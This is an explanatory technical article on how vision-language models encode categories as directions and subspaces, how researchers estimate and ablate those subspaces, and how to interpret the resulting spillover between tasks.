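# Shared directions in vision-language models and the effects of removing subspaces

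## How a vision-language model represents categories

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that processes both images and text. Given a photograph of a street, it can pick the matching caption or answer questions about the name on a shop front, the number of parked bicycles or whether the bus is left of the tree. The model turns both images and text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and everything it does with an image depends on the information in them. The information needed for one kind of task often lies in a small part of these vectors. Researchers can delete this part, run the model again and measure how much worse it performs.

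Researchers who delete part of a model measure the resulting drop in performance by category. A category is any class of inputs that is scored separately: an object class, a type of question, a family of tasks, or a modality (images as opposed to text). Deleting the part that serves one category usually lowers performance on that category and often changes performance on others. These side effects matter to engineers who want to switch off one ability, such as reading text that an attacker has planted in an image, without damaging the rest. They are also evidence about which abilities use the same parts of the model.

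### Two designs

Two designs dominate vision-language models, according to the survey *Vision Language Models* (2025). A dual encoder places images and captions in one space and compares them there. A generative model feeds image features to a language model, which generates an answer.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known dual encoder, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network encodes the image and another encodes the text. A linear projection then maps each output to a vector in a shared embedding space. For each training batch of N matching pairs, the model computes the cosine similarity of all N × N image-text combinations. This similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle. Training raises the similarity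 of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

After training, CLIP can classify images into classes that nobody labelled for it. The user writes a short text for each class, encodes the texts, and picks the class whose text vector makes the smallest angle with the image's vector. The text vectors act as the readout, the computation that turns an activation into an answer. When all the vectors are scaled to length 1, this readout is linear because each class's score is a weighted sum of the entries in the image vector.

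LLaVA, the model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), shows the generative design in its simplest form. A CLIP image encoder produces a grid of features, and a trained matrix converts each feature into a vector the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes these visual tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question. A token is a single position in the sequence, usually a word or a piece of one. *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that recent models have converged on this arrangement. In Qwen2.5-VL, for instance, image patches enter the context just as word embeddings do, according to the summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

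Its successor Qwen3-VL adds a second route, called DeepStack, which takes visual features from several depths of the image encoder and injects them into several layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In the original DeepStack, the later injections carry finer crops of the image, whereas in Qwen3-VL they carry the same grid at the same number of tokens (*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

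A model's design may affect where in the network an ability is most vulnerable. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) disrupted five generative models' ability to read text, layer by layer. Qwen3-VL-4B, which uses DeepStack, was most sensitive about halfway through its layers, while two models that take in all visual tokens at the input were most sensitive within the first quarter. The link to DeepStack is plausible but weakly tested. All three DeepStack models came from the Qwen family, and the smallest was most sensitive at layer 26 of 28.

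### Activations, directions and subspaces

Both designs pass vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms its input and feeds the result to the next. The vector at a given layer is called an activation. A language model has one activation for every token at every layer. Qwen3-VL-4B has 36 layers, and each of its activations consists of 2,560 numbers. Each number is the output of one unit, or neuron.

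If a layer had only three units, each activation would be a point in a room, with its three numbers giving the distance east, north and up from one corner. A direction is an arrow of length 1 at any angle, and the activation's component along it is a single number that may carry information. East and north together span the floor, which is a subspace of rank 2 because rank counts independent directions. Adding northeast leaves the rank unchanged, since northeast already lies in the floor. Removing the floor from an activation moves the point onto the vertical line through the corner, so a point 3 east, 4 north and 2 up moves to 0 east, 0 north and 2 up. Later layers can still use the point's height but not its original position on the floor.

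Researchers call such a removal an ablation. They could also ablate single units, but units are often the wrong things to remove. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why using two features in a plane, where a feature is any property of the input that the network encodes. If each feature lies along the axis of one unit, silencing a unit removes one feature. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to both features, though the features are still at right angles and no information is lost. Silencing either unit then damages both features, while removing one feature's direction still damages only that feature.

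*Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023) learned one subspace from CLIP's embeddings of nouns and another from its embeddings of adjectives. When prompted with an artist's name, an image generator built on CLIP produced a mixture of portraits of the artist and works in the artist's style. Removing the adjective subspace from the prompt's embedding left only the portraits, while removing the noun subspace left only the artwork. These are selected images rather than scores, but they show that removing a subspace can remove one kind of content from a generator's output.

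### More features than dimensions

Work of this kind relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that features correspond to directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation as a sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where each w is a feature's direction and each x is that feature's strength in the current input. Each x can depend on the input in a complicated, nonlinear way, but the activation must be a linear function of the x values.

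This picture has direct support in VLMs. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, rewrote the embeddings of CLIP and three other models as sums of a few directions each, drawn from a large learned set. In one of the models, SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 directions carried about 99% of the total weight. When the researchers repeated the procedure from different random starts, those 512 stayed nearly the same, with an average similarity of 0.92 out of 1. The rarely used directions changed much more, and the average similarity across all 4,096 was 0.16.

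The linear representation hypothesis is false as a universal claim. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are, and list counterexamples to the strong one. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle still fits in a plane, so a rank-2 ablation can remove it, but a rank-1 ablation cannot.

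Results also depend on how the researcher describes the feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A failed search for a "counting direction" might likewise reflect a poor description of counting. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) observes that even a successful linear classifier can separate the values of a concept without there being a consistent direction to manipulate.

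The second idea is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored two at right angles and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. The researchers were unsure how much of this applies to full-sized networks.

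The overlap between d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, measured by summing the squared cosines of the angles between them over all ordered pairs, is at least d(d − m)/m. This bound is 7.5 for five directions in a plane and zero when d equals m. Shi and colleagues consider three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active, its own readout gives the full value and the other two give minus half that value, which a nonlinear step can set to zero. All three features are then usable in two dimensions. But if all three are equally active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

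This small case also shows how superposition affects an ablation. Removing the first feature's direction reduces a readout along the second or third feature's direction to three quarters of its former value, even though those features are related to the first only by sharing a plane with it. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this interference and notes that overlap can also arise from the task. For example, the days of the week may share a subspace because their order matters. In either case, ablating one feature disturbs the features that overlap with it.

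### The removal experiment

The basic experiment has four steps.

1. Learn a subspace from category A. Steinberg and Gal, for example, took photographs that contain text, made copies with the text painted out, and kept the directions along which the activations differed most.
2. Project the subspace out, so that the model runs without the part of its activations that lies in it.
3. Score the model on every category, A included.
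4. Compare each score with that of the intact model.

Repeating the procedure for each category produces a table, with the removed category in rows and the tested category in columns. The example below uses invented numbers. Its first row gives the intact model's accuracy, and the other rows give the change from that accuracy in percentage points.

| Subspace removed | Reading text in images | Counting | Spatial relations |
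|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Reading text in images | −55 | −1 | −2 |
| Counting | −2 | −35 | −15 |
| Spatial relations | −14 | −12 | −30 |

The diagonal is a check on the method. If removing the counting subspace did not reduce counting accuracy, the subspace would not contain what the model uses to count, and the rest of that row would mean little. The off-diagonal entries measure spillover, the change in performance on one category when another category's subspace is removed. Spillover need not be symmetric, and it can be positive, meaning that the removal improves performance. Small values may be noise, since an accuracy of 70% on a test of 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points.

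In neuroscience, a single dissociation is an ablation that impairs function A and spares function B. A double dissociation adds a second ablation that impairs B and spares A. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes double dissociation as the gold standard for modularity in studies of brain damage. In the invented table, reading and counting show a double dissociation. Reading and spatial relations show only a single one, because removing the spatial subspace also lowers reading by 14 points. Counting and spatial relations show no dissociation.

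A single dissociation is weak evidence that two functions use separate mechanisms, because one function may just be more fragile. Reading small print needs finer detail than telling left from right, so mildly blurring all visual information could ruin reading while sparing left-right judgements, even if both used the same mechanism. A double dissociation, where a second intervention impairs left-right judgements but spares reading, rules out this explanation because reading cannot be both more and less fragile than telling left from right. It may still not establish that the functions have separate modules.

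Steinberg and Gal tested how removing a text-reading subspace affects other tasks. When they removed five directions at each of layers 17 to 19 in Qwen3-VL-4B, text-reading accuracy fell by 56.2 points. Accuracy on spatial relations fell from 81.5% to 79.5%, while counting accuracy rose from 91.4% to 95.7%. They suggest that text reading competes with other visual features for room in the activations, so removing it frees capacity. The counting gain is uncertain because it comes from the setting they judged best out of 14, and for another setting (three directions at layers 17 to 20) they report a gain of 2.1 points in one place and a loss of 3.5 points in another. They removed no counting or spatial subspace, so their data could show at most a single dissociation.

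The results for InternVL3.5-4B look quite different. Removing one direction at layer 2 lowered text reading by 68 points and spatial relations from 69.2% to 25%. One possible explanation is a shared direction, whose removal changes performance on two or more categories because each of them uses it. In the invented table, counting and spatial relations might both depend on directions that encode the positions of objects.

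If removing a subspace lowers accuracy on two tasks, that does not by itself prove that the tasks share a representation. A subspace learned from counting questions can pick up whatever else those inputs have in common, such as cluttered scenes. Because of superposition, removing it can also damage unrelated features that overlap with it. The removal may also leave activations unlike any that the later layers received in training, which lowers performance on every task. When Steinberg and Gal removed five directions instead of one at layer 2 of InternVL, accuracy dropped to 4% on spatial relations and 6% on general visual questions. This looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a representation shared by text reading and spatial judgement.

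Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The fifth, causal use, requires that an intervention change behaviour through the claimed pathway. A drop in the spatial score shows that behaviour changed, but not that it changed through that pathway. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) removed one language's subspace from bilingual models and tested the other language. For this reason, it also ran the test with a random subspace of equal rank and with a subspace from a separately trained model.

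## How a category's subspace is learned

The removal experiment begins by learning a subspace, and an error at this step distorts the later results. For example, if a direction learned for beds also encodes bedrooms, removing it damages both, and the damage to bedrooms can be mistaken for spillover. Researchers use five main estimators, which can return different directions from the same examples. Each starts from activations at a chosen layer, usually one vector per example, such as the last token's activation or the average over all tokens.

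### Difference of means

The simplest estimator takes two sets of examples, one from the category and one from outside it. It averages the activations in each set and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Scaling v to length 1 gives a single direction. The two sets can differ in size and their members don't need to be paired, as *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) points out, but the method handles only yes-or-no labels, so it can't directly use a graded label such as the number of objects in an image.

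Anything that differs on average between the two sets ends up in v. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) found that CLIP's image and text embeddings have different averages, and that a linear classifier can tell them apart. A researcher who compared captions about dogs with photographs of other animals would therefore get a direction that mixes "dog" with "is a caption". *From Stories to Features* (2026) also mentions, in its review of concept vectors, that one direction may be too crude for a varied category.

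### Principal components of matched pairs

Matched pairs, whose members differ only in the category, remove many of these accidental differences. For example, Steinberg and Gal compared a photograph with a copy whose text they had painted out. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent for language models by comparing the same request under an instruction to comply and under an instruction to refuse. The estimator subtracts one activation from the other in each pair, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at a right angle to the first, and so on. Keeping the top k components gives a subspace of rank k.

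Sharma and colleagues centre the pair differences by subtracting their average before computing principal components. That average is the difference of means, so centring removes the change that all pairs share. For example, if two pairs have differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and centring leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first principal component is then (0, 1), at a right angle to the shared change. *Toward universal steering* avoids this by multiplying each difference by +1 or −1 at random, which makes the average roughly zero without removing the shared change. The problem may help explain why, according to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), the difference of means often recovers directions better than the centred version does.

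Principal components also capture any large variation that the pairing did not control for. If the painted-out regions range from a small label to a billboard, a leading component may encode the region's size instead of anything about reading.

### Linear probes and repeated probing

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the category from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The weights, scaled to length 1, give the direction. Training chooses weights to separate the examples well, not to describe how the category changes the activation. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calls the probe's weights a filter and the change in activation a pattern, and proves that for yes-or-no labels the pattern equals the difference of means.

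A layer with two units shows why the distinction matters for ablation. Suppose the category raises the first unit by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged. Each unit also has normally distributed noise with variance 1, and the noise in the two units has a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is (1, 0), but the best probe uses the direction (1, −0.8), because subtracting 0.8 times the second unit cancels much of the noise in the first. With equal numbers of examples in each class, this probe is right 80% of the time, compared with 69% for a readout along the difference of means. However, the difference of means is the better direction to ablate. No linear probe can beat 50% after researchers remove it, while a new probe still reaches 59% if they remove the original probe's direction instead.

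The formula (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the noise covariance and I is the identity matrix, gives the probe direction when λ is small and the difference of means when λ is very large. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies a similar family, which runs from a probe to the difference of means. *CausalGym* (2024), which compares several estimators by intervening on language models, notes that the difference of means has been surprisingly effective at erasing linear features.

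Repeated probing, known as iterative null-space projection, deals with the leftover information by running more rounds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, applied it to VLM embeddings in order to remove information about gender, race and age:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Project the embeddings off the directions in the classifier's weights.
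3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and project off its directions too.
4. Stop when a classifier does no better than chance, or after a set number of directions.

The subspace is the span of all the directions removed, and it can be larger than necessary. In the two-unit example, the second round removes the only direction left, so the method deletes the entire activation to achieve what the difference of means achieves with one direction.

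Chance accuracy also shows only that linear classifiers can no longer detect the concept. In a bird-classification task, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that projecting out a concept can leave information about it that a quadratic classifier recovers from the covariance of the activations.

The opposite error is to remove something that the model never used. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) stresses that probing is correlational, so a probe can succeed on information that later layers don't use. This error would show up on the diagonal of the ablation table.

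### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns directions without labels. It approximates each activation h as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. In its basic form, it computes feature strengths f = ReLU(Eh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then a reconstruction Df. Training adjusts E, b and D to make Df close to h while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each column of D is a direction, and D usually has many more columns than h has dimensions.

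The output is therefore a dictionary of features, from which the researcher must still build a category's subspace. One way is to find the features that are more active on the category's examples than on others and take the span of their columns. This requires labels again, and the selection also reflects any accidental differences between the two sets of examples.

Such a dictionary is useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. For example, Fel and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to identify misleading concepts automatically in a collection of chest X-rays. The advantage is less clear for a category that researchers can already label. *From Stories to Features* cites evidence that difference-of-means vectors can outperform sparse autoencoder features at detecting concepts and steering models. Rare categories pose another problem. The rarely used directions that Papadimitriou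 and colleagues found in VLM embeddings changed considerably between training runs, so a subspace built from such directions could change too.

### Contrastive training of a map

Saha and colleagues learn subspaces for two functions at once. They multiply the activation by a square matrix Q and divide the entries of the result into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and a residual for everything else. Without the residual, all the remaining information would have to go into the blocks for A and B.

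For vision models, A might be the content of an image and B its artistic style. The training pairs then consist of the same scene in two styles, or two scenes in the same style. For the content block, training minimises

−log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, xⱼ)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity of two images within the block, x⁺ is the same scene in another style, the xⱼ are the images used for comparison and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes them. The loss is low when the block makes the two versions of a scene more alike than unrelated images. A second loss does the same for style. Both resemble the loss that trained CLIP to match images with captions.

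Saha and colleagues tried three kinds of Q. A permutation just reorders the units, so it works only if the two functions already use different units. A rotation can find subspaces at any angle to the units, provided the subspaces are at right angles to each other. A general invertible matrix removes the right-angle requirement, though they limited how unevenly it can stretch the space.

The choice changes what an ablation removes. Suppose A's feature points east, B's points northeast, and the activation contains 3 units of A and 2 of B. An ordinary projection off A's direction leaves only 1.4 units pointing north, because it also removes the eastward part of B. An invertible map can set A's coordinate to zero and leave B's 2 units intact. Invertible maps separated content from style best in most of the vision models that Saha and colleagues examined.

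This estimator picks up anything the members of a pair happen to share. For language models, the researchers used paraphrases to learn a subspace for meaning, and acknowledge that paraphrases often share many words. The subspace may therefore partly capture shared vocabulary. Training is also sensitive to settings such as the size of each block and the learning rate.

### An early demonstration: parts of speech in CLIP

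The 2023 study *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* showed early on that ordinary word lists can yield useful subspaces of a VLM. Its premise was that nouns mostly describe the objects in an image and adjectives their appearance. The researchers dropped every word that belongs to more than one part of speech, then embedded the remaining 112,219 nouns, 18,021 adjectives, 7,295 verbs and 3,910 adverbs with CLIP's text encoder.

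For each part of speech i, they looked for k directions along which its own words have large components and the other words have small ones. If Xᵢ holds the embeddings of class i as columns and W holds the k directions, the objective is to maximise

(1 − λ)‖WᵀXᵢ‖² − λ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖WᵀXⱼ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. For centred data these terms measure variance. Setting λ to 0 gives the ordinary principal components of class i, with nothing to stop the other classes from varying along them as well. Setting it to 1 gives the directions along which the other classes vary least, even if class i hardly varies there either. The researchers used 0.5.

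No step-by-step training is necessary. The objective equals the trace of WᵀCW, where

C = (1 − λ)XᵢXᵢᵀ − λ Σⱼ≠ᵢ XⱼXⱼᵀ

and the best W consists of the k eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the weighted variance of class i along that direction minus the weighted variance of the others. Dividing each term by the number of words in its class keeps the nouns from dominating. Computing all four subspaces took 1.1 seconds once the embeddings were ready.

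CLIP's embeddings have length 1, so they lie on a sphere, and a projection would move them off it. The researchers therefore mapped the embeddings to a flat space that touches the sphere at their average, learned and applied the subspaces there, and mapped the results back to the sphere.

To test classification, they projected each image's embedding onto the noun subspace and compared the result with the class names as usual. With the smallest of three CLIP models, accuracy rose on 14 of 15 datasets. It rose from 56.5% to 57.8% on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, and from 37.8% to 44.7% on facial expressions, but fell from 62.5% to 61.0% on flowers. With the largest model, accuracy rose on 11 of the 15. These results are only limited evidence of a compact noun subspace, because the subspace had rank 500 in a 512-dimensional space, so the projection removed only about a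 dozen directions. It did matter which directions were removed, since projecting onto the same number of ordinary principal components left ImageNet accuracy unchanged.

The researchers tested how projecting out the noun and adjective subspaces affected generated images rather than classification. For most prompts they again removed a large subspace (768 of 1,024 dimensions), although 32 dimensions were enough to stop artists' names from producing portraits. Removing the adjective subspace also blocked legitimate descriptions such as "stormy" and "red".

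Narrower subspaces were more precise. One for gory images, learned from 371 phrases, shows the effect of the subtracted terms. When the researchers learned it without those terms, removing it also disrupted the generation of cranberry juice, but the model could still draw the juice when they used the four parts of speech as contrast.

Later work addressed several gaps in this study. Zhao and colleagues learned subspaces from images of people instead of word lists, and measured what other information each removal destroyed. Saha and colleagues learned two subspaces together and, in small recurrent networks, removed each to see which task's performance dropped. In *Fisher-IRG*, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) questioned the use of variance, since activations may vary a lot along a direction that has little effect on the model's predictions. They instead measured how sensitive the output is to small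 movements along each direction, and looked for directions where this sensitivity is high around changes of meaning and low around changes that preserve it. In their tests on language and vision models, the resulting subspaces distinguished the two kinds of change better than variance-based ones did. The original question also remains open in simpler settings, such as static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (2026) asks whether parts of speech have their own directions in these embeddings.

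### Choosing the rank and the layer

If the subspace's rank is too low, removing it leaves information about the category in the embeddings, and if the rank is too high, the subspace also captures information about other categories. Zhao and colleagues found both errors when they removed 1, 5 or 10 age directions from CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings of faces and then trained new probes for age, race and gender.

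| Age directions removed | Age accuracy | Race accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% | 71.4% | 94.7% |
| 1 | 60.2% | 71.5% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 69.6% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 29.6% | 30.8% | 55.5% |

Removing one direction had no effect. Removing five halved the accuracy for age and barely affected race or gender. Removing five more hardly lowered the accuracy for age any further but destroyed most of the information about race and gender. Zhao and colleagues put chance for the nine age groups at 11.1%, so the remaining accuracy of 30% suggests that much age information was left. But if the groups differ in size, a classifier that always guesses the largest one scores above 11.1%, and 30% may already be close to chance. In that case, the last five directions had little to do with age.

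Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model, Gemma-2-9B. They learned subspaces for five categories of request that the model should refuse, then measured how much removing each one changed the model's margin, the difference in log-probability between two responses. Removing a rank-1 subspace shifted the margin by 2.1 on the category's own requests and by 1.2 on the others. The shifts were 4.3 and 3.8 at rank 2, and 4.2 and 5.1 at rank 3. The third direction increased the effect on other categories but not on the category's own requests. They chose rank 2, but compared the ranks in only one model at one layer.

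The right rank also depends on how fine-grained the category is. In *LiteEmbed* (2026), the first principal component of CLIP's text embeddings separated broad groups, such as a British Shorthair cat from an SUV. The fourth more clearly separated similar classes, such as two breeds of cat, so a rank-1 subspace learned from the same mix of classes would miss the differences between breeds.

Whether two categories appear to share directions can depend as much on the layer as on the rank. In three language models with 24 to 70 billion parameters, Sharma and colleagues found little overlap between categories in the early layers and a sharp rise in the middle and late ones. The effect on other categories of removing one category's subspace rose similarly. In a VLM with DeepStack, later injections of visual features could restore what an earlier ablation removed. Ablating the final embedding of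 a dual encoder avoids this problem, because the only later step is comparing it with the other embedding.

### Separate data for learning and testing

In a space with thousands of dimensions, an estimator can find a direction that fits the training examples but doesn't reflect any real difference between them. If a researcher labelled 2,000 images by tossing a coin, a linear probe on Qwen3-VL-4B's 2,560-entry activations could almost certainly separate the two groups perfectly, because it has more weights than there are images, but it would score about 50% on new images.

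Researchers therefore learn the subspace on one set of examples and measure the damage on another. Choosing the rank and layer requires a third set, because when many settings are compared on the test data, the best result is partly due to chance. Sharma and colleagues divided their 100 requests per category into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The parts-of-speech study tested its subspaces for gore and artistic style less strictly, using words from the lists that had produced them. But it did include one informative new case, in which removing the artist subspace also blocked imitations of the painter Qi Baishi, whose name was not on the training list.

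Scores also depend on how researchers divide the data into training and test sets. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) trained probes on captions and scored them on altered versions. With a different division of the captions, the score for spatial relations in CLIP fell from 0.066 to 0.040, and the score of a baseline that only counted words fell from about 0.36 to 0.17. Near-duplicates in both sets, such as two crops of one photograph, can inflate a score in the same way as testing on the training set.

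A good score on new data does not guarantee that a subspace is stable. Sharma and colleagues removed a component tied to the decision to refuse, then relearned each category's subspace from resampled training examples. They measured overlap as the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, which is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The mean overlap was 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. The researchers call the subspaces highly reproducible because random ones would overlap by less than 0.001. But the subspaces of different categories overlapped by 0.67, 0.27 and 0.33 in the same models, averaged over more layers. In Llama and Mistral, two estimates for the same category were hardly more alike than estimates for two different categories.

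### Categories that occur together

Separate test data does not help when two categories occur together in both sets, as text and signs often do, or beds and bedrooms. Suppose a model encodes beds and bedrooms with equal strength in two perpendicular directions, b and r. Half the training photographs contain a bed, and 90% of those show a bedroom, compared with 10% of the rest. The difference of means for "bed" is then b + 0.8r, because bedrooms are 80 percentage points more common in the photographs with beds. For "bedroom" it is r + 0.8b. The two estimates have an overlap of 0.95, although the true directions have none. Removing the "bed" estimate cuts the readout for bedrooms by 39%, which would look like evidence of a shared representation.

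A probe can partly avoid this, because it can learn to ignore the room when the bed is easy to detect. When the bed is small or half hidden, the room is useful evidence, so the probe will give it weight. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) shows how strong this reliance can be. Its classifiers used scores for named concepts to predict the type of bird in a photograph, on a dataset in which waterbirds usually appear against water. Retraining a linear classifier without the background concepts raised accuracy on its two worst groups of images by about 13 percentage points.

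Researchers can break this association by adding training images of beds in shops and hospitals, and of bedrooms with no bed in view, until each category is equally common with and without the other. In the example above, this would reduce the difference of means for "bed" to b alone. Matched pairs also work if the edit is narrow enough. Painting out only the letters on a sign gives a direction for text, while painting out the whole sign gives a direction for text and signs together.

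## What determines the damage to each category

When researchers remove a subspace, the damage to each category depends on how much of that category's activations lies in the subspace and how heavily the readout relies on that component. For a linear readout, a short calculation gives the exact damage.

### The projection

Let the columns of a matrix B be k perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. Then Bᵀh lists the activation's components along these directions, and BBᵀh is the part of h that lies in the subspace. The ablation subtracts a multiple of this part:

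h′ = (I − αBBᵀ)h

Setting α to 1 removes all of BBᵀh, a value between 0 and 1 removes some of it, and a negative value enlarges it. The removed energy is ‖BBᵀh‖², the squared length of what a full ablation removes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, applied this formula to ten configurations of multimodal models. They used α = 1 in six of them. For three others, they chose the smallest tested strength that gave a stable, selective effect without a general collapse. They confirmed these choices on separate questions, but the rule still favours strengths with little spillover, so the results are not directly comparable with those at α = 1.

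### How much the margin falls

The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of its rival. If both scores are weighted sums of the activation's entries, so is the margin, m = wᵀh. In CLIP, for example, w is the text vector of the correct class minus the text vector of the rival class. Substituting h′ for h gives

m′ = wᵀh − α wᵀBBᵀh

so the margin falls by α wᵀBBᵀh. Written out for the individual directions b₁ to bₖ, the loss is

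α [(w·b₁)(b₁·h) + … + (w·bₖ)(bₖ·h)]

Each term multiplies the readout's weight on a direction by the activation's component along it. If either number is zero, removing the direction does not change the margin. Removing category A's subspace therefore lowers category B's margin only if B's activations have a component in that subspace and B's readout uses that component. For example, the activations for a photograph of a shopping street may have a large component in the text-reading subspace because of the street's signs. If the question is how many bicycles are parked there, and the counting readout gives that component no weight, removing it does not affect the answer.

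A term can also be negative, when the component shifts the readout toward the rival answer. Removing the direction then raises the margin. This could explain why counting improved when Steinberg and Gal removed text reading, without the freed capacity they suggested. Positive and negative terms can also cancel, so removing a plane may do less damage than removing either of two directions in it.

A category's average loss is the average of this expression over its examples. This loss can be large even if the average component is zero. In left-right questions, for instance, a position component might be positive for objects on the left and negative for objects on the right. The sign of w changes with the correct answer, so the product is positive in both cases.

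### A worked example

Suppose activations have three entries and every example in a category has the same activation and readout:

- Category A has h_A = (1, 2, 0) and w_A = (0.6, 0.8, 0).
- Category B has h_B = (2, 0, 1) and w_B = (0.8, 0, 0.6).

Both margins are 2.2. The table gives the loss of margin when α is 1.

| Direction removed | Loss for A | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of h_A | 2.20 | 0.32 |
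| Direction of h_B | 0.48 | 2.20 |
| First axis | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Second axis | 1.60 | 0 |
| Third axis | 0 | 0.60 |

The direction of h_A is (1, 2, 0)/√5. B's activation has a component of 2/√5 along it and B's readout has a weight of 0.8/√5, so removing this direction makes B lose 1.6/5 = 0.32. A's activation also has a component of 2/√5 along the direction of h_B, but A's readout has a weight of 1.2/√5, so removing that direction makes A lose 2.4/5 = 0.48. The squared cosine between the two directions is 0.16 and the removed energy is 0.8 in both cases, so the asymmetry comes entirely from the readouts. Sharma and colleagues measured much larger asymmetries in language models.

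The first axis is a shared direction because both categories use it, though B depends on it more. The second axis is private to A. A private direction lies in one category's subspace, at a right angle to whatever that subspace shares with those of other categories. Removing the second axis does 1.6 of damage to A and none to B.

### From margins to accuracy

Most studies report accuracy, which does not fall in proportion to the margin. Suppose the margins of individual questions in a category are normally distributed around the category's average margin, m, with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is then Φ(m), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than m. Both categories in the example start at Φ(2.2), or 98.6%. Removing the first axis lowers A to 94.5% and B to 72.6%. B loses 2.7 times as much margin as A, but more than six times as many percentage points of accuracy.

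Even equal losses of margin can produce very different losses of accuracy. In the following cases the margin falls by exactly 1.

| Initial margin | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 34.1 |

The first row shows a ceiling effect. The category is so easy that most answers stay correct despite the loss, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the ablation had not affected it. A floor effect hides damage when accuracy starts near chance. If a model answers 55% of two-choice questions correctly, it can lose only five points before it reaches chance. Accuracy can fall below chance only if the ablation makes the model systematically wrong.

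Comparing margins avoids both effects, but the spread of margins differs between categories. A drop of 1 in the margin matters more in a category where margins have a standard deviation of 0.5 than in one where it is 2.

The ablation can also change the spread of a category's margins, so accuracy can improve even when the average margin falls. Removing the direction of h_A lowers B's average margin from 2.2 to 1.88. If that direction also accounted for three quarters of the variance in B's margins, the standard deviation would fall from 1 to 0.5. The average would then be 3.76 standard deviations above zero instead of 2.2, and accuracy would rise from 98.6% to over 99.9%.

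### Overlap and its chance level

Researchers often use principal angles to compare subspaces before ablating anything. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to all the earlier pairs, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of the matrix B_AᵀB_B, where the columns of B_A and B_B are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces. The overlap is the average of the squared cosines.

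Suppose A's subspace in the example is the plane of the first and second axes, and B's is the plane of the first and third. The principal angles are 0° and 90°, so the overlap is 0.5. Two planes in four dimensions can also have an overlap of 0.5 when both angles are 45°. These planes share no direction, and neither contains a direction perpendicular to the whole of the other. Because the overlap is the same in both cases, the separate angles are needed to distinguish them.

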